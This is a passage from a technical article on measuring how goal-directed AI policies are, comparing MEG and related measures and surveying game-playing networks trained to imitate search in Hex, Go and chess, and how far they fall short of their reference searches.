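where the maximum is again over β. The same holds for tasks with many decisions if v is the expected total utility. This also follows from the definition, and it has a surprising consequence. Take the two earlier policies that each lose 0.01 per decision, one by always choosing the action worth 0.99 and the other by choosing the worthless action once in a hundred times. Both have a MEG of 0.38. The consistent policy has lower entropy, but it is further from every soft-optimal policy, and the two differences cancel exactly.

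For a stated objective and a fixed task, MEG ranks the policies that beat random play in the same order as the value gap does, so it is no better than the gap at separating the pursuit of an objective from competence at it.

Unlike the gap, MEG corrects for difficulty. If a chess position has 30 legal moves and only one wins, a policy that finds it has a MEG of log 30, or 3.4. If 15 of the moves win, a policy that picks a winning move has a MEG of only log 2, or 0.69. The gap is zero in both positions, though finding the only winning move is much better evidence that the policy is trying to win.

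The two measures also disagree about policies that do worse than random. Because β can be negative, a player who always finds the quickest way to lose has as high a MEG as one who always finds the quickest way to win. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a player a negative score instead. The size of the score would still show that the player is not losing by accident, whereas a large gap could also come from clumsiness.

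### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind carries it an extra square up. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

One experiment replaced some of an optimal policy's moves with random ones. The MEG fell from 2.4 at a random-action rate of 0.1 to 0.20 at a rate of 0.5, and was below 0.01 from 0.7 upwards. A second version of the measure, for unknown objectives, trains a small neural network to find the utility function over squares that best predicts the policy. This version gave 26.1 at a rate of 0.1 and 2.9 at 0.5.

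At 0.1, the KL term, which is the part of MEG that resembles the gap, removes most of the true reward's score. No utility function can score more than the first two terms of the formula, log A − H(π) summed over the decisions, so the score of 26.1 means those terms come to at least 26.1. The true reward scores only 2.4, so its KL term must be at least 23.7 nats. The likely reason is that random errors take the agent onto the cliff as readily as onto a harmless square, while a soft-optimal policy makes serious errors much less often than minor ones. A mostly competent agent can therefore score low on MEG if its serious errors are as frequent as its minor ones.

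In the other experiment, all the policies were optimal and the size of the goal varied:

| Goal squares | MEG, true reward | MEG, best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When there are more goal squares, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at the goal. The scores for the true reward mostly fit this pattern, although the last one rises slightly. The value gap would be zero for all four policies, so it would not distinguish them.

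The right-hand column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for only those squares predicts its route better than the true reward does. For the larger goals, then, the best-fitting objective is not the one that produced the policy. (For the one-square goal, the best reward found does worse than the true one. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search may miss the best utility function, so these scores are lower bounds.)

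Both experiments are very small. Computing MEG requires soft-optimal values for every state the policy might reach, which is infeasible in chess. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the underlying model has a single agent in an otherwise random environment. They argue that with two agents that respond to each other, such as two mice, the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Estimating the gap takes much less computation because a tester can run a search from a sample of positions.

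### Objectives that fit any policy

Any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation perfectly maximizes a utility function that gives 1 for whatever that policy does and 0 for anything else. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that all such policies get the highest possible MEG if utility may depend on the policy's own actions. They say that scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would therefore not be very informative. The amortization gap has the same weakness, because an optimizer that maximizes this utility function would choose the same actions as the policy.

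MacDermott and colleagues solve this by defining utility over outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. In chess, the natural outcome is a win, draw or loss. A utility function over these three results has too few values to encode a policy's habits, so a network that had only learned to expose the enemy king could not get a perfect score through a tailor-made objective. But someone has to choose the outcomes, and a policy can be strongly directed at something nobody thought to measure. They therefore say that a low score indicates a lack of evidence for goal-directedness rather than evidence against it.

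They mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a reason for caution. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. One of their degenerate descriptions pairs a reward for "doing what this policy does" with a planner that greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward. They argue that this pair is about as simple as any description of the policy can be, because any correct description contains enough information to generate the policy, and a short program can turn the policy into the degenerate pair.

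This argument applies only when the planner can vary. If the tester requires a planner that looks ahead and maximizes the result, "win the game" is a much shorter objective than a list of everything a chess network would do. Measuring the gap does fix the planner, because the tester chooses the reference optimizer in advance, so a small gap is evidence only for the combination of that objective and that optimizer.

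Even with a sensible choice of outcomes, means and ends are hard to separate. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if decisions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the policy is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the distant one, provided the utility function is not fixed in advance. For example, a player's first ten moves affect the result only through the position they lead to, so a player who scores highly for aiming to win will score at least as highly for aiming at certain positions after ten moves.

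The scores also depend on which situations come up. Two policies that differ only in their first move may visit different parts of a maze, and their scores can differ by any amount. If the maze has no cheese, every mouse has a MEG of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is then also the highest possible score, so it isn't evidence that the mouse is uninterested in cheese. The gap is also zero in this case, which is more misleading because a gap of zero looks like perfect performance.

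### Agents, devices and sampled rewards

Assuming that a policy pursues a goal may predict its behaviour well, but a simple rule might predict it better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare the two kinds of explanation in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a device by listing its response to each input, and an agent by what it optimizes. They start with equal odds, calculate how probable the observed behaviour is under a mixture of devices and under a mixture of agents, and apply Bayes's rule to find how likely the system is to be an agent.

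They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The agents sought one of the balloons and made occasional random errors. The devices reacted to the square in front of them and to their own last move, so there were 24 possible inputs and about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were over 900 to 1 that it was an agent.

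Another triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when the shortest route was 36, a large gap by number of steps. The odds that it was an agent were still nearly 100,000 to 1, higher than for the triangle that took the shortest route to magenta. The blue balloon was hard to reach, and no simple reaction rule explained how the triangle got there. Orseau and colleagues also had one triangle head for magenta and then turn to green. With a single fixed goal, the agent model predicted this path even worse than the device model did, but with occasional changes of goal it predicted the path well. The same triangle would have a large gap if measured against either balloon alone.

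The policy network of AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, is an amortized policy that Orseau and colleagues use as an example. It plays well even without tree search. They call such a system entirely reactive, but say that it may still strongly invite a description in terms of goals. Describing its mechanism means listing a great many weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" takes a few words. By this standard, a policy can be an agent without doing any search, so the standard is behavioural.

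The comparison between agent and device descriptions depends on how one penalizes complexity. If only program length counts, a device description can include a planner, so it is never much worse than the agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting running time as well. That would matter for distilled networks, which gain speed by replacing a short but slow procedure with a long list of weights.

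*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) defines a policy's goal-directedness without specifying a goal. The measure is the probability of getting the policy by drawing a random reward function and solving for a near-optimal policy, divided by the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random.

In a small invented example, an agent can move from any of three rooms to any other or stay put, and its reward depends on which room it is in after each step. For almost any reward function, the only optimal policy is to go to the best room and stay there. Three of the 27 deterministic policies have this form, one for each room. Each has a probability of 1/3 by the first method and 1/27 by the second, for a ratio of 9. The policy of never leaving the current room has a ratio of zero, because it is optimal only if all three rooms are equally good, which has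 probability zero. If each move could have its own reward, though, never leaving would be optimal for some reward functions, and part of the problem of tailor-made objectives would return.

For larger problems, Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of policy. They generated 10,000 random environments with 10 states and 4 actions, solved half of them, and assigned random policies to the rest. The most informative feature was how often a policy chose to stay in its current state, which random policies did more often.

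They also fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama 2 on mathematics problems, training some on every token (a word or piece of a word) and others on one random token per answer. They meant the single-token training to resemble a rare reward, which calls for foresight. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds of model by their internal activations, and it still worked on models trained on a second set of problems. The style of training therefore leaves a detectable trace, but calling that trace goal-directedness requires a further assumption.

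The three-room case shows a limitation of the amortization gap. If an agent heads for its favourite room from any starting point, a tester who picked a different room as the objective would find a large gap. Xu and Rivera's ratio and the version of MEG with an unknown utility function would both show that the agent is goal-directed, but not what its goal is.

### Weak players who are trying to win

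adamShimi (2020), in *Focus*, imagines a match between AlphaGo and AlphaZero. AlphaGo would lose consistently, but it would be odd to conclude that it had stopped trying to win. With AlphaZero as the reference optimizer, AlphaGo would have a large gap, so the gap fails this test. MEG does little better. The 70 percent policy scores 0.08 even though a weak maximizer reproduces it exactly, and only a long record of its choices would set it clearly apart from a random policy.

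adamShimi proposed a measure called focus to deal with this. Give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and collect every policy that reinforcement learning could produce from that reward, including half-trained ones. A system's focus is high if its policy is close to any member of this set. The difficulty is deciding which policies belong. Training could start from any policy and stop at once, which would put every policy in the set. adamShimi suggested a minimum amount of training, perhaps enough to update the value of every state, but abandoned this idea in the discussion that followed.

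In that discussion Rohin Shah gave the example of someone who likes sweet things and tries an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. A policy trained on every state would avoid the fruit, so the person would seem less focused on sweetness by comparison, even though they had no way to know the fruit was bitter. The gap has the same problem when the reference has information that the policy lacks.

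Michele Campolo raised a different difficulty. In his example, an agent on a row of N squares can either advance one square or return to the start. One agent has learned to reach square 9 and another to reach square 10. Their policies differ only at square 9, where the first agent returns and the second advances, so for large N they are almost identical by action disagreement. If both start at the beginning and the objective is to reach square 10, the first agent never gets there, and its value gap is as large as possible. If the objective is to reach square 9, the second agent gets there once every 10 steps instead of every 9 and loses only a tenth of the value. The size of the gap depends heavily on the objective, which is a good reason to measure both policies against both goals.

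A follow-up post, *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, replaced focus with several numbers. One is efficiency, the number of steps an optimal policy would need divided by the number the system took. The triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon would score 36/66, or 0.55. Another is the value lost by not choosing the best action, divided by the value of that action. A commenter objected that adding a constant to all the values changes this ratio, though it should not change the agent's preferences. If the best action is worth 1 and the chosen one 0.5, the loss is 50 percent, but adding 9 to both reduces it to 5 percent. An amortization gap expressed as a percentage of the reference's score has the same flaw. Subtracting the score of random play from both scores removes it, and *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a scale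 of this kind, with 0 for random performance and 1 for the best that a model's own capabilities allow.

This adjustment for capability is also the best reply to the problem of the weak player. The tester can reduce the reference optimizer's budget until it does about as well as the policy. The value gap is then close to zero by construction, so the evidence has to come from individual choices. Suppose two chess networks are both as strong as a search that looks three moves ahead. The first makes the mistakes of a limited optimizer, going wrong mostly where the winning idea takes more than three moves. The second plays familiar openings perfectly but blunders in simple positions it has never seen, which a limited optimizer would not do.

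MEG already involves a kind of matching, since the best β is the one at which the soft-optimal policy has the same expected utility as the observed policy. But how often a soft-optimal policy makes an error depends only on how much utility the error loses, not on how hard it is to avoid. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the difference with an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. When finding the orange star takes a harder search, the agent goes to the blue one. The best path isn't any longer, so a soft-optimal model can't explain the change, but a model of an agent that looks only a few steps ahead can.

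Jacob and colleagues estimate this search budget from behaviour, along with the goal if it is unknown. They tested the method on simulated maze agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method predicted 44 percent of the agents' moves, against 20 percent for a soft-optimal model, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly. The agents chose their moves using the kind of search the method assumes, so the result shows only that the method works when its assumption is true.

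In a harder test, on human chess, Jacob and colleagues trained a network to imitate human moves and then added a Monte Carlo tree search guided by that network. The estimated search budgets were higher for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games, as expected if the budgets reflect actual thinking. But the imitation network alone predicted 42.1 percent of moves, and adding search with estimated budgets raised this only to 44.2 percent. If a model with no search predicts moves nearly as well, the good fit of a limited-search model is weak evidence that the moves came from searching.

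Two measures differ in how they treat mistakes. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) represents a system by a reward function for which its behaviour would be optimal, and measures how far that function is from the reward of an ideal agent. It first removes differences between the rewards that could not affect the best choice. But treating behaviour as optimal means counting a weak player's blunders as part of what the player wants. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, instead compare an agent's moves with what would be best given its own beliefs, which they decode from its activations. This lets them separate some mistakes about the world from a lack of direction.

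Any such allowance for limitations makes it possible to explain away behavior that doesn't serve the supposed goal. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is trivial, because the planner can ignore the reward and output the policy anyway. Their more troubling argument is that a reasonable description of an agent always has an opposite of about the same complexity, with both the reward and the planner reversed. For example, AlphaGo's defeats are consistent with a program that tries to win with limited skill, but also with one that has the goal of losing and systematically picks the moves it rates worst for losing. Observing more games would not show which description is right, because both predict the same move in every position.

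A matched comparison is therefore meaningful only if the tester fixes the type of optimizer beforehand and varies only its budget. This may be too strict. In a comment on adamShimi's post, xuan distinguishes how much an agent searches from how well its rules of thumb guide the search, and a weak player may fall short on either. Letting both vary would cover more kinds of weak player, but would also make it easier to find an optimizer that matches a policy with no goal.

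## Experiments that train networks to imitate search

In board games the gap is easy to measure. A tester chooses a search program as the reference, fixes its budget and has the network play against it. Researchers have run many such matches, mostly to build stronger programs, and the results show what widens and narrows the gap.

They usually report the outcome as a difference in Elo rating, a scale that comes from competitive chess. If one player's rating is D points above another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

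1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 rating points means an expected score of 64 percent, and a lead of 400 means 91 percent. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so ratings from separate tournaments can't be compared unless the tournaments share a player whose rating stays fixed.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, turned the imitation of search into a training loop called expert iteration. The expert is a tree search, and the apprentice is a network that learns to reproduce the expert's choices. The algorithm has seven steps:

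1. Start with an initial apprentice, which can be an untrained network.
2. Build the first expert, a tree search that uses the apprentice's move probabilities to decide where to look.
3. Let the current apprentice play against itself, and collect positions from those games.
4. Run the expert on each position and record its answer, for example the move it chooses.
5. Train a new apprentice to predict the expert's answers.
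6. Build a new expert by putting the new apprentice inside the search.
7. Return to step 3, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Step 3 matters because an apprentice makes weaker moves than its expert and so reaches different positions. If it learned only from the expert's games, it would have few examples of the positions its own mistakes lead to.

Anthony and colleagues tried this on Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. They used a 9 by 9 board. Before running the loop, they trained a network to imitate a Monte Carlo tree search that used no network and ran 10,000 simulations per move. In an earlier attempt of this kind, on Atari video games, the network performed much worse than the search even with 800,000 training examples.

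One experiment compared two training targets: the move that the search chose, and the share of simulations that each move received. The second target penalizes the network less for confusing two moves that the search rated almost equally. After 100,000 examples, the network trained on chosen moves failed to predict the search's move 47.0 percent of the time, and the network trained on simulation shares failed 47.7 percent of the time. Yet the network trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, because its disagreements with the search did less harm to its play.

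Anthony and colleagues then collected 100,000 new positions from this network's play, ran the search on them and retrained the network on all the data so far. They did this three times. The network gained another 120 points and won 87 of 162 games (54 percent) against the search it was trained to imitate. With so few games, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 61 percent, so the two were about equally strong. They don't report how often the final network and the search chose different moves. Unless the extra data greatly changed the network's predictions, it matched the search's strength while often choosing different moves.

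There are two likely reasons an apprentice can do this. Many Hex positions have several good moves. Also, this search judged positions with random playouts, so some of its errors were random, and these partly cancel out when a network learns from hundreds of thousands of answers. Chess networks that imitate people can also outplay them by sticking close to the networks' own most probable moves, as Badanin (2026) notes in a survey of earlier work in *CHSM8*.

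The network's gap, and therefore how directed at winning it appears, depends on which search it is compared with. Its gap was about zero against the plain search. When Anthony and colleagues put the same network inside the search, the combination won 97 percent of its games against the plain search, which corresponds to a lead of about 600 points. Measured against the combination, the network therefore had a gap of roughly 600 points, with no change to its weights. Extra computing doesn't explain the difference, because consulting the network halved the speed of the search, and the plain search with twice as many simulations scored only 56 percent against the original.

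The gap closes and reopens like this in every round of expert iteration. Step 5 brings the apprentice closer to the current expert, and step 6 produces a stronger expert, because a search with better guidance finds better moves. Anthony and colleagues explain that the speed of learning depends on how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice that guides it and how much of that lead the next apprentice recovers. In their longest runs, late apprentices comfortably beat the experts of earlier rounds. The loop depends on the gap because a network can't improve by imitating a search that plays no better than it does.

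Their search also tries every legal move at least once, so the apprentice never learns to ignore a move completely. AlphaGo Zero, a related program for Go, adds random noise to the network's probabilities for the same purpose. Either method would also reduce the blind spots that a reference search shares with the policy under test.

Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradient Search*, measured the gap at several points in training. They were testing a search that stores no tree and instead adjusts the last part of the network as it simulates games. They used it as the expert for 450 epochs, or stages of training, on the 9 by 9 board. They also trained networks in the style of AlphaZero, with an ordinary tree search as the expert. The table shows the lead that 800 simulations of ordinary tree search had over the same network without search, and converts it into an expected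 score:

| Network | Lead of search, Elo | Expected score without search |
|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9, epoch 10 | 481 | 6% |
| 9 by 9, epoch 230 | 244 | 20% |
| 9 by 9, epoch 450 | 171 | 27% |
| 9 by 9, AlphaZero style, end of training | 123 | 33% |
| 13 by 13, AlphaZero style, end of training | 269 | 18% |

The gap shrank by almost two thirds between epochs 10 and 450. This may be because the network played better, leaving search fewer mistakes to correct, rather than because it became more goal-directed. 9 by 9 Hex is small enough for some programs to play perfectly. The AlphaZero-style network for the larger board had a gap more than twice as large as that of its counterpart for the smaller one. This is more likely because winning is harder on a larger board than because the network was less directed at winning.

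### Go, and trading training for search

The gap in Go was far larger. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues independently developed the same training loop for AlphaGo Zero, which they described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Anthony and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo Zero used roughly 100,000 times as much computation in training as the Hex program. It was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network alone played its most probable move every time. The lower rating is close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 using search and 176 graphics processors.

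A difference of 2,130 points implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. Nobody tests this directly, because the ratings are linked through games against players of intermediate strength. The gap also depends on how long the reference player can search. AlphaGo Zero had 5 seconds per move in this tournament, while a search took about 0.4 seconds in the first training run. A game of Go usually lasts for hundreds of moves, so a small average loss per move can add up to almost certain defeat. The Elo gap reflects the combined effect of all these moves and is therefore a poor measure of how bad a typical move is.

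Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator", a procedure that takes a policy and returns a better one. Grill and colleagues later made this idea more precise. Silver and colleagues also trained a comparison network on games between strong human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the program that used it was much weaker. Agreement with human experts was therefore a poor guide to strength, as agreement with the search had been in Hex.

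*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saved 2,800 snapshots and played them against each other. On the largest board, a program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search, down to a minimum of one position. At that rate, a program that examines 225 positions per move could play equally well without search if it were trained with 100 times as much computation.

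Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, and offers a simple explanation for why the two trade off so evenly. A search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network across every position that might come up. Training takes more compute, but its benefits carry over to every later move.

A gap against a fixed reference therefore partly measures how much computation went into training. More training may make a policy more goal-directed, but Jones saw no jump in strength that might mark a new way of choosing moves. Strength grew smoothly with computation, by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in the range where training helped. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results for Connect Four and Pentago. Smooth ratings can hide abrupt changes inside a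 network, so something like search could still emerge, but a falling gap can't show when that happens.

### Chess with a fixed expert

In expert iteration the expert keeps changing, but Ruoss and colleagues used a fixed one, Stockfish 16. They extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games on Lichess, a chess website. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position to estimate the player's chance of winning after it, which produced 15.3 billion labels. They trained transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters to predict these labels.

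*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, learns from searches in the same way as AlphaZero's. Ruoss and colleagues then held a tournament that included both programs, each run in three ways. The policy-only version plays the network's most probable move. The value-only version evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leads to the best one. The full version runs 400 simulations of tree search.

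| Program | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9% |
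| Leela, with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The largest transformer was rated 412 Elo points below its teacher, a version of Stockfish, which implies an expected score of about 8.5 percent against it. The policy-only versions of AlphaZero and Leela were 693 and 566 points below the full versions, which implies expected scores of 1.8 and 3.7 percent.

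The size of the gap depends greatly on which version of Stockfish is the reference. Both versions take about a second and a half per position, but the teacher divides its time equally among all the legal moves, including hopeless ones. The other version can concentrate on promising moves. Its rating is 224 points higher, which widens the transformer's gap to 636 points. The teacher therefore had a considerable search error of its own.

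The value-only versions fall between the other two. Comparing positions one move ahead recovers 31 percent of AlphaZero's gap and 22 percent of Leela's. Part of this may be because the networks learned to judge positions better than they learned to propose moves. The transformers also do a little explicit optimizing when they pick the highest-scoring legal move, although they consider no replies. Some of the programs in the table are therefore partly amortized policies and partly explicit optimizers.

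The puzzles are positions from Lichess with a known winning sequence, and a program gets credit only if it plays every move of the sequence. The largest transformer solved almost as many as AlphaZero did with search, though it was 171 points weaker in the tournament. Only 1.33 percent of the starting positions appeared in the training data, so a lookup table can't explain its success. This result doesn't show whether the network does something like search or recognizes features that tend to go with winning moves.

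Larger networks did better, but with diminishing returns. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters gained 234 points, while roughly doubling the size again gained 40. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether further scaling would close the gap. They also ran many smaller experiments, most of them with networks of about 9 million parameters and data from a million games. Several of these changed how well the network played without changing the goal of its training:

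- **Depth.** With the number of parameters held constant, networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7, 40.5, 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 percent of a smaller set of puzzles.
- **Choice of positions.** Training on each distinct position equally often gave 83.3 percent. Repeating positions as often as they occur in real games, which means seeing common openings again and again, gave 49.9 percent.
- **Architecture.** A convolutional network, the type that AlphaZero uses, solved only 17.3 percent, though Ruoss and colleagues did not tune it much.
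- **Quality of the labels.** Giving Stockfish ten times as long per move made no clear difference, with 84.0 percent at 50 milliseconds and 83.3 percent at 500.

A search proceeds in steps, and a network has only as many steps as it has layers. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that transformers may learn to carry out repeated computations layer by layer. A network that did so should benefit from depth, and these networks mostly did, up to 16 layers. But depth also helps networks with many tasks that involve no planning, so this is weak evidence that they learned such computations.

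The result for labels suggests that the small network, not its teacher, limited performance. A stronger teacher would have widened the network's gap while barely changing how well it performed.

A network's strength also depends on what it learns to predict. When Ruoss and colleagues trained three networks on the same number of examples, the two that learned to predict chances of winning were about 250 Elo points stronger than the one that learned only Stockfish's preferred move. They think this may be largely because a single best move carries no information about the alternatives. In Hex, too, the network that learned how the search had weighed every move beat the one that learned only the move it chose.

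The formula used to score a network's predictions during training also affects the gap. With the same data and network sizes, *Stop Regressing* (2024) compared two ways of scoring a predicted chance of winning. One treats all wrong answers alike, and the other gives partial credit for answers near the right one. Partial credit raised puzzle accuracy nearly to that of AlphaZero with 400 simulations, closing most of the remaining gap on puzzles.

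### Winning positions that the network does not win

The largest transformer had a Lichess rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer several explanations, including differences between the two pools of players and tactical mistakes that programs punish more reliably. Another is that people resign when they are clearly lost, while programs play on, so the network has to deliver checkmate, which it sometimes failed to do.

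The cause, as in the earlier example of the slower mate, lies in the labels. Stockfish reports an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, which Ruoss and colleagues converted into a chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

The scale doesn't represent the number of moves to a forced mate, so all forced mates got the same label. Ruoss and colleagues then divided the scale into 128 equal bins and blurred the labels slightly across neighbouring bins. The top bin starts at 99.2 percent, which by this formula corresponds to an advantage of about 13 pawns. A player who is a queen and a rook ahead is therefore in the same bin as one who can give mate next move. The blurring preserves a trace of the difference between 99.3 and 100 percent, but the labels still don't distinguish a mate in two from a mate in twenty.

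In a winning position, several moves may therefore score close to 100 percent, and tiny errors in the network's estimates determine which one it plays. As a result, the network switches between winning plans, and every extra move is another chance to blunder. If the chance of throwing away the win were 0.5 percent per move, the total chance would be 2.5 percent over 5 moves and 26 percent over 60.

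Repetition is a related problem, because a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. Ruoss and colleagues had their program check whether its next move would make a position occur for the third time and, if so, score that move as a 50 percent chance of winning. But the network couldn't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

This matters for the question of maximizing, because by its labels the network may be making no mistakes at all. Suppose it shuffles its pieces for 40 moves in a position with a forced mate, and each move keeps the mate available. Every one of those moves has the highest possible label, so the value gap is zero at each step, and yet the game may end in a draw. Action disagreement would be high, since Stockfish would have given mate long before, but disagreement is often high when nothing is wrong. Only the results of complete games reveal the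 problem. **A policy can maximize its estimated chance of winning at every move and still not win.**

The labels also estimate the chance of winning if a player as strong as Stockfish takes over after the move, so the network learned to copy evaluations that are slightly wrong for its own, more fallible play. A mate in twenty is as good as a mate in two for a player that never errs, but a player that sometimes blunders and is trying to win would choose the shorter mate because it leaves fewer chances for a mistake.

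Amortized policies may still be able to pursue a win to the end, because the network's drifting may come from its training labels. Stockfish prefers shorter mates because it counts the moves to mate, which the labels left out. A search that gave every forced win the same score would face the same ties. Retraining the network on labels that favour faster mates would show how much of the drifting comes from the labels. If the drifting stopped, the network would finish its games without remembering any plan, because the best-scoring move in each position would be the one that brought mate closer. Its persistence would then come from how the positions were scored, even though it would look like a sign of commitment to a goal.

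### Searchless chess since 2024

Newer networks have outperformed those of Ruoss and colleagues (2024). *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares of the chessboard as a unit. Its policy-only version was rated 2347, on a scale that fixes Ruoss and colleagues' largest network at 2299, and used about one-thirtieth of the computation.

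*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) improved how the network represents relations between squares, such as lying on the same diagonal. On a similar rating scale, its policy-only version reached 2374 and its value-only version 2466. The policy-only version used 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, against 427 billion for the 2024 network. In a comparison between small networks trained on the same data, the new representation added 83 rating points over a standard one, so another part of the gap depends on how well a network suits chess.

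Search has also benefited from this progress. Putting the new network inside Leela's search made the full program over 100 points stronger, and versions of the program beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. The gap reopened, much as it does in expert iteration. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, though these come from a separate rating list. In October 2026 Badanin still described programs with deep search as far stronger than any network without it.

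The network can evaluate individual positions more accurately than a search engine. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela drew against Stockfish from a lost position by setting up a fortress, a defence that the stronger side cannot break through. Their network alone assigned 92.8 percent probability to the only move that draws, and rated a draw as the most likely result. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated its position as easily winning, as it did for over 100 more moves. A tester using Stockfish as the reference would have counted the network's correct evaluation as an error.

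Research also shows where Leela's current network goes wrong. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tested the network without search on forced mates of different lengths, taking most positions from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). To solve a position, the network had to keep the mate available at every move.

| Length of mate | Solved | Implied accuracy on the first move |
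|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the published figures. After the right first move in a mate in five, a mate in four remains. If that mate is as hard as a typical mate in four, the network gets the first move right about 75 percent of the time (58.0 divided by 77.2). So longer mates are harder for the network even at the first move, and the scores don't fall only because there are more moves to get right.

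A limited optimizer would make this pattern of mistakes. But longer mates are also more varied, so a network that relied on familiar patterns would probably do worse on them too. Evidence about the network's internal computation, including the evidence of look-ahead that *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* discusses, can better distinguish between these explanations.

Miłosz and colleagues argue that training a network to imitate search prepares it poorly to play without search, for two reasons. First, the share of visits that a move receives only roughly indicates which move wins most often for a player that can't search. Second, Leela's search chose the moves in the training games, so the network learned from positions that differ from those it reaches when playing alone. Expert iteration addresses the second problem in step 3 by taking positions from the apprentice's own games.

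To correct both problems, they had the network play against itself without search and learn from the results. The best version gained about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of about 8. They warn that this figure is partly luck, since they picked the best of many versions. Either the mismatch weakens the network's play only slightly, or 2,000 training steps were too few to fix it.

In the same research, Miłosz and colleagues trained another copy of the network on puzzles alone. Its accuracy on a separate set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, but its rating fell by 258 points, and it scored 22 percent in 1,000 games against the original. The copy may have learned to look for winning combinations that weren't there, since every puzzle contains one and most positions in a game do not. Its gap shrank by almost half when measured on puzzles but grew much larger when measured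 in games.

Some recent networks are hard to classify as either amortized policies or explicit optimizers. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a network that predicts a series of future moves before selecting its next move, without running a search program. Like a search, it represents possible futures, but training determines which ones it represents and how it uses them.

Badanin's own network can change its style of play on request. It learned from about a billion human games and then from written descriptions of how people had played. One request raised the share of games in which it castled queenside from 13 to 94 percent. Another tells it to attack the king at all costs and sacrifice material, and Badanin measures how many Elo points the network loses as a result. Badanin warns that this figure can't distinguish faithful attacking from bad play. Reckless attacks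 fail against an accurate opponent, so a large loss could mean that the network is following the request faithfully.

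## Tests in which the positions or the goal change

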